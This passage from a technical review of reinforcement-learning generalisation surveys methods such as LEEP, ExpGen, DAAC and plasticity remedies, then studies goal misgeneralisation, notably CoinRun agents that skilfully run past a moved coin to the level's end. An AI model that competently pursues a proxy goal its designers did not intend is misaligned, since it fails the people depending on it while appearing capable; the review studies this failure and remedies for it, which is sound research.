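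The best choice can even be optimal in none of the environments. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in one environment and −2 in another, action B does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. Each action then averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should do nothing and get 0, although doing nothing is optimal in neither environment. An agent with memory could try A once and then stick with whichever action gives the reward of 1.

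This suggests one reason why added randomness helped in CoinRun, and why sampled actions beat greedy ones in Miner. But randomness has to be in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a branching path whose goal is at either the far left or the far right end. The best memoryless policy chooses a side at random at the first fork and keeps to that side at every later fork, so each attempt succeeds half the time. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of nine later forks, its chance of success falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%. An entropy bonus encourages such wrong turns because it rewards randomness at every fork.

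### LEEP

The true posterior is out of reach for a game played from images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), which trains several policies on different samples of the training levels. The algorithm has three parts:

- It draws levels at random, with replacement, to make a separate training set for each of four policies. The sets overlap, but each leaves some levels out.
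- It forms a combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these so that they add up to 1.
- It trains each policy with PPO on its own levels, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

In symbols, policy i minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \text{KL}\big[\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}$$

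where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while another goes left with 0.2 and right with 0.8. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.8, so the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. If both had given left a probability of 0.9, the combined policy would have done so too. It is therefore random mainly where the policies disagree.

The original paper shows its results as curves. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the scores on new levels after 25 million steps of training on 200 levels. The table also includes Procgen's reference score for a policy trained with the screen blanked out.

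| Game | Screen blanked out | PPO | PPO with level encoder | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.0 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 1.0 | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

The improvement in Maze was clear, but in Heist LEEP only just beat the blank-screen policy, and in Dodgeball it did no better than PPO at this stage. LEEP and PPO differed more starkly when trained on just 50 Maze levels. PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained network's, while LEEP's did not.

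To test whether memory alone would solve the problem, Rahme trained a network with memory, called the level encoder, to recognise the current training level from the episode so far, and fed its output to the policy. The encoder identified the level more than 99% of the time, yet scores on new levels did not improve. The agent could already see which training level it was in. It needed practice at acting without knowing how a level worked, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

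The penalty and the use of several policies both seem to contribute to LEEP's performance. In Maze, LEEP scored 5.11 with one policy, 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Four policies trained without the penalty scored 5.78.

However, when Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran the original code on all 16 Procgen games for *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, LEEP beat PPO on new levels only in Maze, Heist and BigFish. It scored 3.2 against PPO's 24.9 in StarPilot and 1.1 against 7.8 in Miner. Its training scores in those two games were also very low, so it had failed to learn even the training levels. LEEP's four policies share the amount of play that PPO gives to one, which slows learning, but doubling the training time did not help in Miner. Another possible cause is that Ghosh and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using only Maze.

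### Exploring on an unfamiliar level

When LEEP's policies disagree, the combined policy chooses roughly at random among the actions they favour, which is a slow way to find the exit of a maze. Zisselman and colleagues replace this random choice with a policy trained specifically to explore.

Their exploration policy is rewarded for how much the current image differs from earlier images in the same episode, rather than for the game's score, so it learns to visit as much of the level as it can. This skill carries over well to new levels. After training on 200 Maze levels, the exploration reward was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while an agent trained to maximise the game score scored 38.8% lower. The 1.7% gap is at the favourable end, since a search over one setting of the method gave gaps between 7.7% and 19.7%, but these are still much smaller than 38.8%. The researchers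 suggest that exploring is harder to memorise because it produces more varied behaviour than heading for a particular goal.

The full method, ExpGen, also trains ten ordinary policies. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of them agree. Making the number random prevents the agent from going back and forth forever between a place where they agree and one where they don't.

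On new levels, ExpGen scored 8.3 in Maze, which means it completed 83% of the mazes, and 7.4 in Heist. In the same experiments, PPO scored 5.6 in Maze and 2.4 in Heist, and LEEP scored 6.6 and 4.5. Replacing ExpGen's exploration policy with random actions lowered its Maze score from 8.2 to 6.2, so most of the gain depends on exploring competently.

Other games benefited much less. In BigFish, ExpGen scored 6.0, against 18.5 for a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features of the image. The researchers also chose the number of policies that must agree separately for each game. In five games, including StarPilot and BossFight, they set it to one, which in effect switches exploration off because a single policy always meets that threshold.

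A further experiment supports this division between games. The researchers trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and the goal and showing only the agent's position, so there was no irrelevant visual detail to overfit to. The agent still solved 85% of its training mazes, by recognising each from where it could and couldn't move, but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Ignoring appearances cannot help when the agent has to work out the maze's layout.

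Exploration is also suitable only when the agent can recover from its mistakes, as it can within a few steps of a wrong turn in a maze. A physical robot may be unable to undo a wrong action. Zisselman and colleagues suggest training several estimates of how good each action is and avoiding actions that score badly on all of them, but they did not test this.

### Exploring more widely in training

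An agent can also gather more information before it faces a new level. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows the benefit on a 5 by 5 grid. In training the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach another, but at test time it starts in a third corner. The agent stores a separate value for every square and action, so any failure at test time can't be due to a neural network.

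The researchers compared two ways of exploring. One agent usually took the action it currently rated highest and occasionally a random one. The other added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, choosing the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is the estimated return, t the number of steps so far, N the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c the strength of the bonus. Both quickly found the shortest path in training. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus found it reliably in 100 runs, while the other's results were worse and much more variable. It had learned little about squares that were off its usual route.

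In image-based games, almost every state is new, so Jiang and colleagues replace the count with the disagreement among several value estimates. Each estimate predicts a range of possible returns. If all of them predict the same wide range, the outcome itself is variable, and further visits will not narrow the range. If their predictions differ, more experience should help. Their method, EDE, explores only where the predictions differ.

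With each game's scores rescaled, EDE's median score on new Procgen levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. Exploring in response to both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse. EDE's average score was also competitive with that of the best policy-gradient method, but EDE needs more computation because it makes multiple estimates.

ExpGen has the agent explore at test time because it will be uncertain on a new level, while exploration in EDE is meant to reduce the uncertainty left at the end of training. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumption that a single policy is optimal in every environment, a better-informed agent could in principle do without exploring at test time.

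### Averaging copies of a trained policy

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original training unchanged and then use distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). They distil the same teacher into N students with different starting weights and average the students' outputs. Researchers have also applied distillation to routing solvers.

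Their theory covers tasks with a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm has to reach a target, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that target. The correct movement relative to the arm is always the same, so a good policy should ignore the rotation. Training covers only a few evenly spaced shoulder positions. If the teacher is optimal in those, then with high probability the students' average return J falls short of the optimal return J* by at most

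$$J^* - J \;\le\; K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where K, C₁ and C₂ depend on the task, the networks and the data. The quantity κ measures how far a test rotation can be from the nearest training rotation. For rotations in a plane it is 2 sin(δ/2), where δ is the largest such angle. With two training positions δ is 90° and κ is 1.41. With four κ is 0.77, and with eight it is 0.39.

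Adding students shrinks only the second term, and four times as many are needed to halve it. Better coverage shrinks the first. The experiment agrees with this pattern:

| Training positions | Students | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Training returns were about 1.17 throughout. Doubling the positions from four to eight helped more than increasing the number of students from one to 100.

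The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, smoothly varying dynamics and rewards, and training contexts that form an exact set of symmetries. Even then, an upper bound on the shortfall may be too loose to be useful. The researchers also tested the idea in Four Rooms, a grid world that breaks most of these assumptions. The teacher scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new layouts. An ensemble of ten students did significantly better than the teacher on new layouts when distilled on the teacher's behaviour from a wide range of starting points. Collecting that data took about 12% more steps than training the teacher.

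In the guessing game, the theorem is about making a better first guess and does not cover what the agent should do if that guess is wrong.

### The same failure in language models

Language models can also reach a high training score by memorising answers. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common policy gradient method for language models. They limited its responses to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and it learned to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on test problems.

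Their alternative, BARL, samples several candidate answers to each training problem and treats each as a hypothesis about the correct answer. It rewards reasoning that abandons a hypothesis when the feedback contradicts it. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.4% with GRPO to 60.3% with BARL for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 63.5% to 65.1% for one with 7 billion. The gains are modest, and a stronger baseline that rewarded progress towards the answer came within a percentage point of BARL on both models.

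In theory, the advantage of adapting can be far larger. *ECHO* (2026) proves that for any number of turns d, there is a task that an adaptive policy always completes, while a policy that ignores the evidence from earlier turns succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d). For five turns, that limit is 1 in 16. The task is built to produce this difference, so the proof gives little indication of how often real tasks resemble it.

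### Environments outside the training distribution

Ghosh and colleagues' argument is about having too few training contexts. It assumes that the prior allows for the true environment, and their experiments draw training and test levels from the same generator. A prior could include environments with altered rules or appearances, but someone would have to decide which alterations to include and how likely each one is.

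LEEP and ExpGen make no such provision. They infer uncertainty from disagreement among policies trained on the same set of levels or on samples of it, so they are likely to miss uncertainty about anything that never varied in training. For example, ten policies trained on ordinary Pong could all learn the shortcut of watching the opponent's paddle. When the opponent stands still, they would probably agree on the wrong action, and ExpGen would not explore.

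An agent that adapts can handle a shift if the new situation is among the possibilities it has learned to consider. In the grid experiment, the new starting square is one the agent could visit in training. Zhang and colleagues tested BARL on a toy task in which a small network sees a digit and has to output it three times. The digit was 0 or 1 in training and 2 at test time. A network trained with an ordinary policy gradient method memorised 000 and 111 and failed on the new digit. BARL succeeded because it rewarded the network for trying new triplets after earlier ones had failed, and 222 was one of the 27 triplets on its list of hypotheses. BARL learned faster and more accurately when the researchers cut the list to 000, 111 and 222, which gave it advance knowledge of the kind of answer the test would require.

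## Value estimates that memorise levels

Many agents learn a value function alongside the policy, and learning it can cause overfitting. PPO, for example, needs value estimates to compute each action's advantage. Agents that learn from images usually use a single network with two outputs, so the policy and the value function share most of their features. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing makes policies generalise badly, because predicting a value requires information about the level that choosing an action does not.

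### The same scene with two values

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game that gives 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the right action in both is to move right. The visible difference is the background, black in one level and blue in the other. But one level is longer, so its reward is further away and discounted more heavily.

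If the discount factor is 0.999 and reaching the goal takes T steps, the value at the start is 10 × 0.999^T. This gives 9.05 for a level of 100 steps and 7.41 for one of 300. A network that ignored the background could not distinguish the two openings, so its best estimate for both would be the average, 8.23, which is off by 0.82 in each case. The network can remove this error by associating a black background with 9.05 and a blue one with 7.41. That association is useless on new levels, because the background has no effect on a level's length. If the policy shares the network's features, it also receives those that encode the background and may come to depend on them.

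The difference is smaller in the actual pair of levels. A PPO agent finished them in 24 and 50 steps, which corresponds to values of 9.76 and 9.51. The agent did predict a higher value for the shorter level.

### Value error and test scores

To test the explanation, Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents per game, one each on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new ones but had a larger value error at the end of training. In a single environment, one would expect agents with larger value errors to score lower, since accurate values usually help the policy improve.

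The explanation predicts this correlation, but the correlation is only weak evidence for it. Values are harder to fit on 10,000 levels than on 200, and more levels also improve test scores for other reasons, so the correlation would probably appear even if the value function did not harm the policy.

In one Ninja level from the same study, the value predicted by the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, so the network evidently had information about how many steps remained. The predictions of the agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. In three games, agents trained on more levels also predicted less varied values for the opening images of 200 training levels.

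### Separate networks and a different extra task

The obvious remedy is to use two networks. However, Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier results from OpenAI in which this severely damaged training. The policy gradient is noisy, and the policy network had apparently relied on the value task to learn useful features. Their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), therefore gives the policy network another task, predicting the advantage. Each cycle has four steps:

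1. The agent plays 16,384 steps with its current policy.
2. The separate value network supplies the estimates needed to compute an advantage Â for each action taken.
3. The policy network makes one pass through this data, improving the policy and its advantage predictions together.
4. The value network makes nine passes through the same data.

In the third step, the policy network maximises

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_{\text{clip}} + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s,a) - \hat A)^2\big]$$

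where J_clip is PPO's clipped objective, S is the entropy bonus, A_θ is the predicted advantage, and α_s and α_a are weights. The value error does not appear, so it cannot directly shape the policy's features.

Advantages depend much less on a level's length than values do. Suppose the agent stands still for one step at the start. Its return falls from V to 0.999V, so the advantage of standing still is −0.001V, or about −0.009 in the 100-step level and −0.007 in the 300-step level. The values differ by 1.64 but the advantages by only 0.002, so recognising the level barely reduces the prediction error. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

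A second method, IDAAC (the added I stands for invariant), also tries to remove information about how far the episode has run. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two images from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first image came earlier. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the policy network's features to make it less certain. The second part minimises

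$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

This penalty is 1.20 when D is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when D is 0.5, where the discriminator can only guess. Features that do not reveal the order of two images also cannot reveal how many steps remain.

Some routing solvers avoid learned values altogether by comparing each solution with an average over several attempts at the same instance.

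### Results on Procgen, and a rerun

The table gives average scores across all 16 games as a percentage of PPO's, after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, later repeated much of the comparison. UCB-DrAC is the automatic augmentation method described earlier. PPG (phasic policy gradient), an OpenAI method, also has separate networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values as well.

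| Method | Training levels, 2021 | New levels, 2021 | New levels, 2022 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 120.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | – |
| DCPG | – | – | 184.5 |
| DDCPG | – | – | 202.2 |

In the 2021 results, PPG did better on training levels and DAAC did better on new ones, as expected if DAAC memorises less. The discriminator added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Gains differed greatly between games. On new levels, IDAAC scored 23.3 in Plunder against PPO's 5.2, but only 6.8 against 5.9 in Ninja, the game used to illustrate the problem. In Heist it scored 3.5, close to the 3.15 that Keshari measured for a random player.

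PPG scored higher than DAAC in the rerun, reversing the original order. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for all games and attribute the higher original scores to settings chosen separately for each game, but the 2021 paper describes a single best configuration. Whatever the cause, DAAC's original lead over PPG does not look robust.

Moon and colleagues also propose a different diagnosis, that the value network memorises individual states more as the number of training levels grows. They measured whether an update that improves the value estimate in one state also helps in others, by comparing the directions of the two states' gradients. The more levels PPG trained on, up to 200, the less the gradients agreed. They attribute this to each level supplying less data when the total number of steps is fixed.

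Their remedy, DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient), goes back to a shared network. For several rounds, the agent improves its policy while a penalty keeps its value predictions unchanged. It then fits the values to all the stored experience from those rounds, while another penalty keeps the policy unchanged. This lets the value function learn from a larger and more varied batch. DDCPG adds the task of recognising which actions and next states really followed from a given state. Nearly two thirds of its average gain over PPO comes from BigFish and Dodgeball, but it did better than PPO in every game except CoinRun.

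If a shared network can perform this well, sharing features can't be harmful in itself. Level length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Moon and colleagues found that lowering the discount factor for PPG's value network from 0.999 to 0.995 improved average scores on both training and new levels. Yet in the Ninja-style example, this change would widen the difference between the two values from 1.64 to 3.83, so recognising the level would reduce the network's prediction error more.

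### Measuring what the features contain

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the mutual information between a network's features and the training level the agent is in. This is zero if the features carry no information about the level. As Raileanu and Fergus had predicted, a separate policy network's features contained less information about the level than a shared PPO network's features (by 20%), and a separate value network's features contained more (by 35%).

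Garcin and colleagues also give a bound that links this information to the generalisation gap:

$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here n is the number of training levels, I(Z;L) is the information that the policy's features Z carry about the level L, and every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. In a game with values of up to 10, D is 20. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, I(Z;L) is log 200, or 5.3, and the bound is 4.6 points. Reducing the information by 20% lowers the bound only to 4.1. Adding levels can lower it much further, because n is in the denominator.

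Separating the networks improved PPO's scores on both training and new levels. The separate version also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the benefit. Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the separation matters more than the choice of extra task. This result conflicts with the 2021 paper, in which DAAC beat a version that predicted values instead.

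PPG performed better than separate PPO, even though its policy network retained 75.5% of the information about the level available in the images, compared with 52.3% for separate PPO. The amount of level information in the features is therefore a poor guide to test scores when comparing different algorithms. Garcin and colleagues found that training the policy network to predict values helped only with large, varied batches. They suggest that the network learns facts about value that hold across levels from such batches, which would also explain DCPG's success.

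The value network still influences the policy when the two networks are separate, because it affects the advantages and, through them, which states the agent visits. The policy network may also influence the value network. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that value networks overfit more when the policy network is small.

### Loss of plasticity

An agent's training data keep changing, because a better policy reaches different states. Over time, a network can become worse at learning from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in PPO agents, which learn only from experience gathered by their current policy. The agents played CoinRun and a grid game about collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Training lasted ten rounds, with one of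 three changes between rounds:

- Permute: the image is scrambled in a new way.
- Window: 100 new levels replace the previous 100.
- Expand: 100 new levels join the existing ones.

One agent kept its weights from round to round, while another started each round with new random weights. In the grid game, the agent that kept its weights fell behind the other on the training levels in the permute and window conditions. The window result is surprising because the new levels came from the same generator, so earlier practice should have helped. In the expand condition, earlier practice did help on the training levels, but the agent generalised worse than the one that started over each round.

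An agent that memorises does well on its training levels and badly on new ones, whereas an agent that has lost plasticity does worse than a fresh network would on the same training levels, and often on new ones too. The generalisation gap may not show a loss of plasticity, because the training and test scores fall together. Juliani and Ash expect a cure for lost plasticity to raise both scores, whereas they define overfitting as a case where better training performance harms generalisation.

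The two are harder to separate in practice. *AltNet* (2025) notes that some researchers use "plasticity" to mean the ability to generalise, and others use it to mean the ability to keep improving on the training objective. The expand result would count as a loss of plasticity only in the first sense. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, restored training performance in the grid game but had inconsistent effects on new levels.

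Agents with larger weights and more dead units, which output zero whatever the input, tended to have lost more plasticity, but these correlations don't establish a cause. The most effective remedy combined layer normalisation with soft shrink and perturb, which multiplies the weights by 0.999999 after every update and adds a millionth of a fresh set of random weights. Over a million updates, this shrinking alone would reduce the original weights to 37% of their size. Resetting only the final layer did not fully solve the problem, and neither did two methods designed for agents that reuse old experience.

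### Lost plasticity or lost exploration

Some of the measured loss of plasticity may simply result from agents exploring less as they train. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the forces applied to a robot's joints. These agents draw each action from a bell curve whose standard deviation σ sets how much they explore, and σ often shrinks towards zero during training. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the average gradient then grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of the objective at least as fast as 1/σ². Halving σ would at least double the gradient and quadruple the curvature, which makes learning unstable. Earlier work had treated such changes as signs of lost plasticity.

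Their main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapses on this task, but an L2 penalty on the weights prevents this. The researchers recorded how σ changed under the penalty, then imposed the same values of σ on PPO without it. Across 100 runs, this worked about as well as the penalty. A more elaborate method, which reinitialises rarely used parts of the network, scored 20% lower than both when the robots acted without random noise, although earlier work had ranked it first.

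This is strong evidence for that task, but it does not apply directly to Juliani and Ash's agents, which choose from a short list of actions and have no σ. Their policies could still lose randomness in a similar way. One could check this by restoring an old policy's randomness and comparing that policy with a fresh network.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different prediction, that remedies for lost plasticity should matter more when observations are noisy. They trained simulated robots with SAC, a method that reuses old experience, and reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. On average, the advantage of resetting grew with the noise. This advantage came from the two harder tasks, and on one of them it disappeared at the highest noise level. In the most difficult settings, training failed mainly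 because the value estimates suddenly diverged, which a gradual loss of plasticity does not explain.

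## The moved coin: keeping the skill and losing the goal

An agent can play new levels skilfully and still fail if it learned to do something other than what its designers intended. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin always lies at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps. Earlier CoinRun results suggest that this is enough to leave almost no performance gap between training levels and new ones of the same kind. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only if it was in the way.

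The same thing happened in a maze game. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent went to the upper right corner anyway.

### Why more levels do not help

Let R be the actual reward, given for touching the coin, and let R′ be a hypothetical reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In every training level the coin lies at that end, so an episode that earns one reward also earns the other, and every policy has the same return under R and R′. PPO learns about the goal only through the rewards, so its updates would have been the same if the designers had rewarded reaching the end instead.

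The Bayesian argument from the guessing game gives the same answer. If D is the training data, then

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{end} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}$$

because both goals predict the data equally well. If the odds start out even, they are still even after a hundred million levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, came close to testing this literally. They repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million training levels, and their agent also ran to the end.

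Since the data fit both rules equally well, the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some rules more readily than others, determines which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to run to the end because always moving right is a simple pattern of actions.

### Losing the goal and losing the skill

Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure. In a 2022 version of the paper they adopted Shah's term, goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts competently but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. Under this definition, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps to predict what it does, even if the network doesn't contain an explicit goal. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has instead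 lost its capability.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to discover the right order in which to visit coloured spheres. In training it often had a partner that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it followed that partner skilfully past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It scored far below a random policy, so it would have done better if it had lost its skill as well.

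The 2022 version also offers a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. On scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave the first explanation a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led directly to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well.

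*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. This matters in CoinRun because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often.

### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* on the same number of levels and for the same number of steps as Koch and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin 55.50% of the time.

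With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on the trained agent's figure is about 0.2 percentage points, so the 3.63-point difference is probably not luck. Armstrong and colleagues suggest it comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two agents differ in skill as well as in any attraction to the coin. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. Its average reward was nearly the same in both cases, which is better evidence that the coin had little influence on where the agent went.

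Koch and colleagues also compared the values that their agent's network assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The predicted value peaked just before the wall, so a policy that agreed with these estimates would have stayed there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and continued right. The value function had learned to favour the wall while the policy had learned to move right, even though the two shared most of their network.

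Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, go further and suggest that the policy's features don't represent the coin at all. They trained two helper policies on moved-coin levels to decide, at each step, whether the original agent or an expert should act. The helper that received the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the original agent's features called it 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. These results are suggestive, but calling the expert near ledges worked well, so the second helper might not have needed a faint trace of the coin even if the features contained one. Koch and colleagues' maps of which pixels affect the value estimate are also consistent with the coin having a small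 influence.

### Which goal an agent picks up

When the training data fit several goals, it is hard to guess which one the agent will learn. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so colour mattered more than shape.

In a larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some on one object and some on two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The two results are compatible because the objects and networks differed, but they suggest that a rule such as "agents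 go by colour" will not carry over from one game to another.

The agents' choices were still orderly. The researchers gave each object a score, like a chess rating, based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although no agent in this group had to choose between two objects in training. Agents trained on a second object also kept some of their preference for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the agent's preferences considerably.

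### Moving the coin during training

The simplest remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals conflict. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them with the coin always placed at random. Random placement in only 2% of training levels cut how often agents missed the coin but reached the end to roughly a third, and this failure became rarer as the percentage rose. Agents died or got stuck somewhat more often, perhaps because reaching a coin in an awkward place takes more skill than running past it.

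Surprisingly, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels had a large effect. If an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end still gets about 59% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong's did, it loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward in training.

Shah and colleagues varied the distance instead. They placed the coin 80, 90 or 100% of the way along each training level, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. The displacement was small but common enough that running to the end was no longer a reliable way to get the coin. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. They averaged their results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

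Both experiments depended on the researchers knowing that the coin's position was the feature to vary. Shah and colleagues see this as the main difficulty with the remedy, because a training environment has many features that never change and designers can't easily anticipate which will matter.

### Using test levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their method, ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation), needs images from the new environment but no rewards. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. This was possible because the new images showed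 the coin and the end of the level separately.

To settle which candidate reward was correct, the researchers proposed showing a person one typical high-scoring image for each and asking which was right. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two candidates without any human choice, got it in 65.42%.

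Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but that seems too strong because the better agent still misses 28% of the coins. The human choice also provides one bit of information about the reward. The agent practised on moved-coin levels, so its score is not a zero-shot result and isn't comparable with the standard agent's 59.13%. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't describe the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

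An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues let the standard agent request an action from an expert whenever its action probabilities indicated that it was uncertain. This improved its scores, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when the agent detected unusual images or features did no better than asking at random. If an agent's features barely represent the coin, moving the coin is unlikely to make the agent uncertain.

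### Training on levels with high regret

Another approach is to look for the informative levels automatically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still score 1 on the other 99%, so its average is at least 0.99. If training only gets within ε = 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy. More generally, the researchers prove that ordinary training permits goal misgeneralisation whenever the proportion of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε.

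The regret of a policy is the best achievable return minus the return it actually gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst possible distribution of levels Λ:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \text{Regret}(\pi, \Lambda)$$

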